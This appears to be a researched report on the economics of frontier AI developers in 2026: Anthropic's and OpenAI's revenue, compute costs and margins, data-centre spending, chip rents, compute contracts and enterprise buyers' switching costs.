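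A customer's incentive to switch models depends partly on the size of its bill. If testing and adapting to a new model costs $200,000, a company that would save $3 million a year recovers that in less than a month, while one that would save $20,000 a year needs ten years. A developer's largest customers may therefore be the quickest to leave, unless it gives them a discount or a product that is harder to replace.

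## Company accounts: revenue, compute costs and profit

The most detailed record of a frontier developer's costs is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October ahead of its stock-market listing. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that auditors have checked the company's annual accounts up to 2025 but not its figures for 2026.

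### Anthropic's revenue and computing costs

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Its adjusted operating income was $1.62 billion, a margin of 10 percent (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The adjusted figure excludes share-based pay and some other non-cash costs. With those costs included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million.

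Almost all of the headline loss of about $80 billion came from notes that convert into Anthropic shares. The notes became worth more as the company's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash changes hands.

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its computing costs. In the first quarter of 2025 it spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. By the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents. The table adds figures from Tully and Sacra's *Anthropic*. Where they give only the revenue and the ratio, the computing cost is calculated from the two.

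| Quarter | Revenue | Computing costs | Revenue per dollar of computing | Share of revenue left after computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 | −151% |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.04 billion | $2.96 billion | $0.69 | −45% |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 | 28% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 | 52% |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 | 42% |

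Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its adjusted margin, which excludes the donations, fell from 19 to 15 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

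The short-term contracts could explain the whole fall in revenue per dollar of computing. If they cost about 50 percent more than the long-term ones, revenue per dollar would have stayed at $2.08 had Anthropic paid the long-term rate for all its computing. Anthropic's other costs grew more slowly than its revenue. Without the donation charge, its operating margin would have been about 8 percent in both quarters.

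### What is Anthropic's gross margin?

The computing costs in the table evidently include research and training as well as inference, so they can't be used to calculate a gross margin. SemiAnalysis analysts discussing the prospectus put the gross margin on inference at 85 percent and the margin after all computing costs at 41 percent, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* also gives a margin of 85 percent.

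If the computing used to serve customers cost Anthropic 15 percent of its second-quarter revenue, that came to $1.7 billion. The other $3.8 billion, more than two-thirds of its computing costs, would then have gone to research, training and other work unrelated to current sales.

Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin from before the filing were much lower. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) put it at about 44 percent for the second quarter. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shown investors projections of roughly 50 percent, rising to 77 percent by 2028. Both the 44 and 50 percent figures are close to the 52 percent of revenue that Anthropic had left after paying for all its computing that quarter, so the estimates and the filing may differ partly over which computing counts as serving customers. A developer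 has to decide, for example, whether answering free users' questions is a direct cost or a marketing expense.

A change in how Anthropic obtains its chips will also affect its reported profit. It used to buy computing mostly as a cloud service and recorded the whole price as an operating expense. It now leases more of the equipment directly, and Strauss and O'Reilly point out that accountants treat these leases much like purchases, spreading the cost over time. If Anthropic leased equipment worth $5 billion for five years and paid $1.2 billion a year, on average $1 billion of each payment would cover the equipment and $200 million would be interest. Companies subtract interest after they calculate operating profit, so Anthropic's operating profit would be $200 million a year higher than if it had paid a cloud company $1.2 billion for the same computing. Its operating margin could therefore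 rise without any change in its prices or payments.

### Sales through cloud companies

More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Patience explains that Anthropic reports these sales gross, meaning it records everything the customer pays as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. Under net reporting, a company records only what it receives after the cloud company takes its share.

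Suppose a customer spends $100 on a developer's models through a cloud company, which keeps $20, and the developer pays $30 to serve the requests.

| | Counted gross | Counted net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Serving cost | $30 | $30 |
| Gross profit | $70 | $50 |
| Gross margin | 70% | 62.5% |
| Cloud company's share, as a marketing cost | $20 | none |
| Left for training and everything else | $50 | $50 |

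The developer keeps the same $50 either way, but counting gross makes its revenue 25 percent higher and improves its gross margin.

Anthropic doesn't disclose how much the cloud companies keep. If they handled 40 percent of its sales and kept 20 percent of those, reporting revenue net of their share would have reduced third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to about $15.6 billion, and revenue per dollar of computing from $1.72 to $1.58. An inference margin of 85 percent would have fallen only to 84 percent, because most sales don't go through the cloud companies. But if Anthropic continued to report gross revenue and treated the cloud companies' share as a direct cost of sales, the margin would be 77 percent.

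Anthropic counts the full amount that businesses spend on Claude through Amazon as revenue. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller of its models on the Azure cloud and counts only its own share, which Patience puts at about 20 cents of each dollar. Comparing the two companies' revenue therefore makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than comparing customer spending would. If Microsoft also pays to run the models, OpenAI's share is almost all gross profit.

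### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. The *Financial Times* verified the 2025 accounts that Zitron reported, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Figures for 2026 come from press reports.

| Company and period | Revenue | Audited? | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Yes | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | No | Amended prospectus |
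| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | Yes | Leak |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | About $5.7 billion | No | Press report |

The first-quarter figure, about $1 billion more than Anthropic's revenue for the same months, comes from The Information, as cited in Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record*. 金融界 later reported that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had reached $10 billion for the first time. By late November, OpenAI's annual revenue run rate was about $70 billion and Anthropic's was $81 billion, according to a later post by Parekh. A run rate usually extends recent revenue over a full year, but companies calculate it differently. The gap here is small enough that differences in how the two companies count cloud sales could explain it.

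In 2025 the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic were more alike than their sizes suggest, as both companies spent more on computing than they earned. OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main computing supplier, about $16.7 billion. Roughly $6.1 billion of that was in OpenAI's cost of revenue, about 81 percent of which went to Microsoft, and $10.59 billion was for research and development. OpenAI took in 78 cents for every dollar it paid Microsoft, while Anthropic took in about 62 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. The two ratios aren't exactly comparable, because OpenAI also had other suppliers and some of its payments to Microsoft may not have been for computing.

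Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares earlier in 2026, but Brookhart and colleagues considered Anthropic the first developer of its scale to attempt a listing.

### Does each model pay for itself?

A common defence of developers' losses is that each model earns back its training cost, and the company loses money only because it is paying for a larger successor. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion in 2025 to train a model that brings in $2 billion in 2026, after serving costs. During 2026 it spends $4 billion on a second model, which brings in $8 billion in 2027, also after serving costs, and in 2027 it spends $16 billion on a third. The first two models each earn twice what they cost to train, yet the company loses $2 billion in 2026 and $8 billion in 2027.

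A developer can lose money overall if the last model in the series fails, even if the earlier ones succeed. If the third model brings in only $8 billion, the developer will have spent $21 billion on training and collected $18 billion in revenue, because the loss on the third model will exceed the combined profit on the first two.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts are at least consistent with this defence. Its gross profit was $5.6 billion, about half of what it paid Microsoft for research and development that year. Those payments went largely towards future models, so they don't show whether the models then on sale had covered their own, earlier costs. By contrast, if Anthropic's inference margin was 85 percent over the first nine months of 2026, its customers paid about $28 billion more than it cost to serve them, twice the $14 billion the company spent on other computing. At that margin, revenue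 from its current models covered the computing for the next ones, but fell slightly short of also covering all its staff, sales and other costs.

Neither company discloses revenue and training costs for each model, so outsiders can't check whether a given model paid for itself, but they can work out how long it would have to keep selling to do so.

Suppose a model version earns $1 billion in its first twelve weeks, and its market share then halves every twelve weeks, roughly the pace that Zhang and colleagues found on OpenRouter. If the market stays the same size, the version earns $500 million in the next twelve weeks, then $250 million, and so on, for a total of $2 billion. At a gross margin of 50 percent, that leaves $1 billion for training. If the market instead doubles every twelve weeks, growth offsets the lost share and the version keeps earning $1 billion every twelve weeks.

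Revenue can't continue forever even then, because developers withdraw old versions, typically after about sixteen months. The table therefore stops after 72 weeks.

| Market growth every twelve weeks | Total revenue | Left for training at a 50% margin | Left for training at an 85% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.97 billion | $0.98 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 50% | $3.29 billion | $1.64 billion | $2.79 billion |
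| 100% | $6.00 billion | $3.00 billion | $5.10 billion |

If a model version costs $2 billion to train, a 50 percent margin recovers that cost only if the market doubles every twelve weeks. With an 85 percent margin, 50 percent growth every twelve weeks is enough, but the version still loses money if the market stops growing. Profit depends as much on market growth as on the margin, and a developer has to commit to the training cost before it knows how fast the market will grow.

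Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third. A company's growth is only a rough guide to its market's, but if the market's growth every twelve weeks slowed from 100 to 50 percent, a new version of a model would earn a little over half as much towards its training costs.

Anthropic's sales give some support to the example. According to 许, Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis said that models released since April brought in about 80 percent of the company's third-quarter revenue, which leaves about $3.4 billion from older models. In the first quarter, all of Anthropic's $4.7 billion in revenue came from those older models. Their share of revenue fell by four-fifths in six months, close to the pace in the example, but their revenue fell only 28 percent because the company was growing so fast.

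In this case Anthropic's own new models replaced the old ones, so the company kept those customers. This complicates the defence, because Anthropic would have earned some of the new models' revenue from the old ones anyway. Crediting all of it to the new models therefore overstates how much Anthropic gained by training them.

Treating all training spending as investment in growth is also generous. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only a seventh to a quarter of spending on new versions adds to the total value of the versions on sale, while the rest replaces value that older versions have lost. The knowledge a developer carries into its next models lasts longer, but no developer discloses how much of its spending goes towards gaining that knowledge.

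A developer could report a large profit for a year by cancelling its next model, but it would soon lose customers to rivals that kept improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as Anthropic admitting this risk. On this reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use its models to speed up their own development, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Much of its training bill is therefore closer to a running cost than an optional investment.

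### Why Anthropic's margins rose

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing could have risen as much as it did without any change in the margin on serving customers, because the company spread the cost of research and training over far more sales. Suppose that margin had been 85 percent since the start of 2025. Serving would have cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue throughout, while other computing would have fallen from $2.36 to 33 cents per dollar of revenue by the second quarter of 2026. Total spending on that other computing would have risen from about $0.9 billion to $3.8 billion a quarter, but revenue grew 31-fold.

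Serving costs probably fell too. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of power used for inference rose from about $16 million to more than $60 million in a year. Newer chips and better software let Anthropic serve more tokens with the same electricity. Heavier use of its chips and sales of the more expensive Fable models may also have contributed. Higher list prices don't explain the increase, since Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025 and didn't raise it afterwards.

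A shortage of computing may have helped Anthropic keep these savings instead of passing them on to customers. Anthropic signs most of its computing contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, so in a shortage it can charge customers current prices while paying older, lower rates for much of its capacity. That gain ends when the shortage ends or the old contracts run out. In the third quarter, Anthropic needed more computing than it had reserved, and its suppliers took part of the gain by charging more for short-term capacity.

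Other analysts think Anthropic has pricing power. Brookhart and colleagues listed it among the company's strengths in July 2026, and Patience inferred it from the company's many large business customers. In the third quarter, customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. But that growth mostly shows that they found more uses for the models, and it doesn't show what they would do if Anthropic raised its prices and OpenAI didn't.

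Two accounts of what happened when OpenAI became more competitive suggest that Anthropic's ability to charge more depends on staying ahead. In May 2026, Anthropic's models did 57 percent of the coding work of hundreds of engineers at the software company Rippling, and OpenAI's did 16 percent. By October the positions had reversed, according to The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity*, which attributes the change to OpenAI's lower prices. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter mainly on the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's. However, Rippling is only one company, and Anthropic's total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion that quarter.

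Anthropic's accounts best fit a company that had a leading product during a shortage of computing. Rapid growth and cheaper serving did most to improve its finances, and its lead and the shortage together let it keep much of the saving. Anthropic doesn't publish the figures needed to separate the effect of its lead from that of the shortage. Strauss and O'Reilly want developers to report how many tokens they process and their revenue and cost per token, much as American oil producers must report their output, average price and production cost per barrel. Outsiders could then check whether margins last once computing is plentiful.

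Price cuts had only a modest effect on Anthropic's revenue up to September. The company estimated that negotiated discounts and lower prices on new models reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Revenue would otherwise have grown by $6.0 billion, so the cuts reduced growth by about a tenth. But Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5.5 only nine days before the quarter ended, so the fourth quarter will be the first to include that price cut in full.

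## Computing capacity and the contracts that pay for it

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent about $250 billion in all of 2024. They have raised their forecasts for 2026 since January.

| Company | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 | Spent in the third quarter |
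|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

Early guidance for 2027 is even higher, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year. Some of the increase buys no extra capacity because components cost more. Earlier in 2026, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in spending to higher component prices, according to a post on bubbles.town.

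### Is capacity growing faster than demand?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or about 2.5-fold a year. In November it estimated that the world's capacity to run agents, counting every chip sold so far, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The second figure is higher largely because newer chips run agents more efficiently. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

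| Measure of demand | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Early December 2025 to late November 2026 | 46-fold |
| Anthropic's revenue | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 12-fold |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue | 2025 total to November 2026 run rate | 8.5-fold |

A 4.6-fold rise in capacity could serve a 46-fold rise in tokens on OpenRouter if the average token now takes a tenth as much computing. The average token does need less computing than before, because agents keep resending text that the seller has already cached and many customers have moved to smaller models. OpenRouter's small share of the world's tokens may also have changed, in which case total tokens grew at a different rate.

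Revenue is an equally poor measure of the capacity developers need. If prices halve and developers serve twice as many tokens, revenue stays the same. Training also occupies chips long before it brings in any revenue. So although OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew about 4.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's figure for agent capacity, this doesn't show that supply and demand are in balance.

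### Chip rents

Rents are a better early sign of a shortage or glut than company profits because they change first. Rents for Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, fell during 2025 and rose in 2026. By the spring, an index of one-year H100 contracts was up 40 percent, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. List prices collected by IntuitionLabs kept rising into the autumn.

| Supplier | Earlier H100 price per hour | October 2026 | Increase |
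|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, prepaid blocks of time | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 | 15% |
| Runpod | $3.29 (August 2026) | $3.99 | 21% |
| Lambda | $2.99 (2025) | $3.99 | 33% |

The level of rents is harder to establish than their direction. In mid-October, customers of specialist cloud companies were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An analyst who compared one month's advertised price with another month's transaction price could mistake the gap between the two measures for a change in rents.

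Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* covers a longer period and tracks posted prices from 75 suppliers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly rent for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. For chips released since 2024, it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but that group includes some that Nvidia launched after the series began, so part of the increase comes from better chips being added.

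In late November, the implied rent was $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for the newer B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A single week's fall in the B300's rent is weak evidence of a trend.

Token prices fell from October to November, while chip rents rose. Paid use of large models rose 79 percent and the average price fell 39 percent, so customers' spending rose only 8 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Whether sellers' margins shrank depends on how much of the extra use went to small models and cached text, which take less computing.

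### Evidence of rationing

Cloud companies have reported capacity shortages all year. In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found that demand for AI capacity exceeded supply at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, was still reporting excess demand in October (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion that month, but only because capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late.

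Companies that want shareholders to accept record spending have a reason to emphasise unmet demand, so their actions are better evidence of it than their statements. Moonshot AI turned away new Kimi K3 subscribers. Anthropic paid a high price for $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, which it wouldn't have done if cheaper capacity had been available.

The main evidence of spare capacity is weak. *The commoditization of AI models and compute* (Frawley, 2026) cites an unconfirmed Bloomberg report that Meta has explored selling surplus computing to outside customers. Frawley thinks this could mean that some companies are building ahead of their own needs. But a company would also be tempted to sell capacity it could have used itself if rents were high.

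### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, because other companies own nearly all the computing capacity it uses. Its contracts with them are a much better measure of its expansion. Tully counted seven large contracts worth $630 billion, 70 percent of which Anthropic can't cancel. Mowshowitz put its total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

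The two figures differ because they cover different sets of contracts. When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, it left the overall total blank and gave several partial ones, which Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) set out:

| Part of Anthropic's commitments | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fixed or minimum purchases, at 30 June 2026 | $265.6 billion |
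| Leases signed but not yet started, at 30 June 2026 | $321.4 billion |
| Minimum payments added after June | about $245 billion |

These add up to $832 billion, but they partly overlap, so a total of about $800 billion is plausible. Other counts of the same filing range from $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to $750 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

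Anthropic has since disclosed the missing total for its compute commitments, which was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its table of commitments leaves out another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay between 2028 and 2031 for Google's own AI chips.

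Anthropic can leave some contracts early, so it could owe less than the full total if demand collapsed. The contract terms in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion to 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
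| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion to 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion to 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion to 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

If Anthropic uses less computing capacity than it promised to buy from Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has no such guarantee after the first few months. SpaceXAI can also cancel its contract, so Anthropic could lose that capacity during a shortage, when replacing it would cost the most.

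Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic itself has. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. In June, customers were contractually committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic's own minimum purchase commitments were 25 times that, even without the leases.

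OpenAI has not published a comparable list. In November 2025, Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That figure is more than a year old, and outsiders can't tell how much of it OpenAI was legally bound to pay.

### How a fixed bill turns lower prices into a loss

Suppose a developer expects to sell 10,000 trillion tokens next year at $10 per million, for revenue of $100 billion. It signs contracts for $70 billion of computing and has $20 billion of other costs. Then competition reduces the price to $7.

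| Invented case | Revenue | Computing | Other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $100 billion | $70 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Price falls 30%, fixed computing bill | $70 billion | $70 billion | $20 billion | −$20 billion |
| Price and chip rents both fall 30%, and the developer can renegotiate | $70 billion | $49 billion | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Price falls 30%, fixed computing bill, use rises 43% | $100 billion | $70 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |

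In the last case, the developer avoids a loss because customers buy more, and better software lets it serve them with the same chips. If it has to rent more chips instead, it makes less profit. Cheaper chips help only if the developer can renegotiate its contracts, as in the third case.

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. That would be 87 percent of its revenue if sales stayed at November's run rate of $81 billion, compared with the 58 percent it spent on computing in the third quarter. Sean puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion, which could cover a shortfall for some time.

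After the first twelve months, the payments rise to an average of about $117 billion a year, bringing the total Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030 to $451.6 billion. To keep computing at 58 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $200 billion a year, two and a half times the November rate. That is modest for a company that has just grown twelvefold in a year, but the estimate includes only the contracts signed so far.

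Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans capacity around a low-growth forecast, near the tenth percentile of what it expects. This is sensible, but even a low forecast rises during a boom. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were $54.6 billion at the end of that month and nearly five times as much by the following June.

Anthropic's suppliers carry part of the risk because the value of their contracts depends on its ability to pay. Its leases on Broadcom equipment run for five years, whereas some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20. A company that builds a gas plant for those data centres relies on Anthropic, or a replacement tenant, to keep paying through several generations of chips.

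### Borrowing and suppliers that finance customers

Free cash flow, the cash a business has left after its capital spending, fell to $62 billion for the four largest spenders in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta, which must cover any continuing shortfall from savings, loans or new shares. In July, the credit-rating firm Moody's warned that such spending could "threaten credit quality" at all four companies and at Oracle and CoreWeave, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

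Some expansion doesn't show up in these companies' capital spending. Meta is paying 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and other investors will supply the remaining $33 billion. Meta will lease the data centres once they open. By the end of September, Google had promised $924 billion in future purchases. Some of that will later become capital spending, so adding the two figures would count it twice. Anthropic's payments to Google will help pay for Google's data centres.

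Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought $5 billion under an April agreement and may add $15 billion as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and offers it credit to pay the rent. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined one of Anthropic's funding rounds, according to the investment fund GIC.

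Google's recent and possible future investment in Anthropic would cover about a quarter of the minimum Anthropic must pay Google, and Amazon's would cover less than a fifth of the minimum it must pay Amazon. Anthropic therefore has to get most of the money from customers or other investors. The terms are a bigger concern than the amounts, because Google can delay some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which could be when Anthropic needs it most.

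### How many years does a chip last?

Google spreads the cost of a server over six years. In the third quarter, it spent roughly $33 billion on servers and networking equipment, about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure. Spread over six years, that $33 billion reduces profit by $5.6 billion a year. Kshirsagar thinks three years is the longest realistic useful life, which would raise the annual reduction to $11.1 billion. The cash payment is the same either way, but the six-year schedule makes current profits look better.

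The rise in H100 rents supports the longer estimates, because a chip released four years ago would be hard to rent out if it had become useless after three. But a shortage makes old chips valuable, and their value could fall quickly. If competition brought token prices down to the cost of serving them on a GB300, an H100 would earn only a tenth of its full cost, by Nishball and colleagues' figures. Its owner would do better to switch it off if electricity and upkeep cost more than that.

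The useful life of a chip depends partly on the capital cycle. An estimate of six years may prove right if the shortage continues and far too long if it ends.

### Which warning signs are present?

The companies' ratio of capital spending to depreciation must be well above 1 when spending is growing so fast. If spending grew 84 percent every year and the equipment lasted six years, the ratio would be about 2.8, close to the large miners' ratio of 3 in 2012.

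| Warning sign | Judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending far above depreciation | Present | Spending is up 84% in a year |
| Spending above the cash the business earns | Present | Three of the four largest spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter |
| New competitors | Present | The number of sellers on OpenRouter more than tripled between November 2024 and December 2025 |
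| Large share sales | Present | Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and then filed to list its shares |
| Suppliers financing their customers | Present | Google, Amazon and Broadcom all offer Anthropic money |
| Dangerous levels of debt | Unclear | Moody's is concerned, but the four largest spenders still had positive combined free cash flow over the year |
| Token prices falling faster than serving costs | Unclear | Token prices are falling while chip rents rise, but each token may need less computing |
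| Falling chip rents | Absent | H100 rents rose through 2026 |
| Idle capacity | Absent | Only the unconfirmed report about Meta points to it |
| Cancelled projects and write-downs | Absent | Cloud companies plan to spend more in 2027 |

The industry shows nearly all the signs of heavy investment and none of a glut. Capital cycle theory predicts this while new capacity is still under construction, but the same pattern would appear if demand later filled everything the industry builds. The leases Anthropic had signed but not started by June begin between 2026 and 2028, so rents in those years will be a much better test of the theory than rents today.

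## Business customers: surveys, switching costs and rules

Frontier developers can pay for the computing they have ordered only if businesses keep buying, and many of those businesses can leave at short notice. Few of the organisations that survey business buyers about their plans are neutral, since some have invested in a developer and others sell advice or software to the same buyers.

### What buyers plan to spend

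In June 2026 large companies were starting to balk at the cost of AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. Part of the evidence was a survey of 951 companies worldwide by Bain & Company, a consultancy that advises businesses on automation. It found that 37 percent had aimed to cut costs by 11 to 20 percent, but nearly 40 percent of those that measured the result had saved 10 percent or less. These figures are weak evidence about language models because they cover automation programmes in general, including older software that follows fixed rules, although Axios described the savings as coming from AI.

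Bain found that, despite earlier disappointment, 90 percent were raising their budgets again, this time for AI agents. But 44 percent planned to pay for AI out of savings from earlier automation, and those savings had often fallen short.

Later surveys also point to higher budgets. Morning Consult, a polling company that sells access to its panels of managers, surveyed 3,003 US managers in July 2026. Its report *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) says that 64 percent of those at companies with at least 5,000 employees expected to spend more with their current AI suppliers over the next year, compared with 84 percent at companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees. EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026) reports that 59 percent of executives in a survey by the consultancy Capgemini said AI spending was well above expectations or budget.

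Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found in payment records from Ramp's customers that 1 percent of businesses supplied 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. In October the median business in that top 1 percent spent $10,200 per employee on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median business overall. Total spending rose only 1.65 percent from September.

Most surveys count every company equally, so their results can be badly misleading about revenue. In Morning Consult's survey, 36 percent of the largest companies said they might replace a main AI platform within a year. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers, of which ten pay $80 million in total and the other 990 pay $20 million. If 36 percent of customers leave, the developer loses about $7 million if all of them are small, and $87 million if they include the ten largest.

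### How buyers choose

Most large companies already use several suppliers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reported in January 2026 on a survey of 100 senior executives for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. In that survey, 81 percent of the companies were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. In Morning Consult's survey, 44 percent of the largest companies had added a platform over the past year and only 5 percent had reduced the number they used.

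The investors' surveys disagree about who is ahead. Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz put OpenAI at about 56 percent of large companies' spending on models. *2026* (2026), from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimates that by September Anthropic had 55 percent of business spending on model APIs and OpenAI had 31 percent. Menlo's estimate drew on a September survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元*. Each investor found a company it had backed in the lead, but some of the difference is probably real. Andreessen Horowitz left out AI coding startups, and Anthropic is strong in coding. Anthropic also grew very fast between the two surveys.

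Buyers say they care more about quality than cost. At the largest companies Morning Consult surveyed, 78 percent of managers called accuracy very important, and 75 percent said so of security and privacy. Total cost ranked eighth of twelve factors. Among companies that had changed their AI set-up, 49 percent gave better quality as a major reason and 22 percent gave lower cost. By contrast, the software vendor Dataiku found that 55 percent of chief information officers had switched models at least once, mainly to save money.

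Morning Consult surveyed managers of all kinds about platforms such as Microsoft Copilot, whereas Dataiku surveyed executives who run their companies' technology about the underlying models. A buyer who puts accuracy first may still pick the cheaper of two equally accurate models, so a low ranking for cost protects a developer from price competition only if its product is noticeably better. Developers evidently think price matters. In November, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 at 20 percent less than the version it replaced.

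### The work of changing models

Most companies that change models have to do substantial extra work. In October 2026 the news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reported that 47 percent of their companies had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year. Of the companies that had switched, 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 percent needed more than a month. At 45 percent of them, the new model did worse, and the company had to rework the application or go back to the old model.

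These figures don't show how well a developer can keep its customers, because VentureBeat counted any change of model, including an upgrade to the same developer's next version. If, for example, moving to a rival's model costs $200,000 in engineering and upgrading to the same developer's next version costs $150,000, only the $50,000 difference discourages a customer from leaving. The customer has to do one or the other because developers retire old versions.

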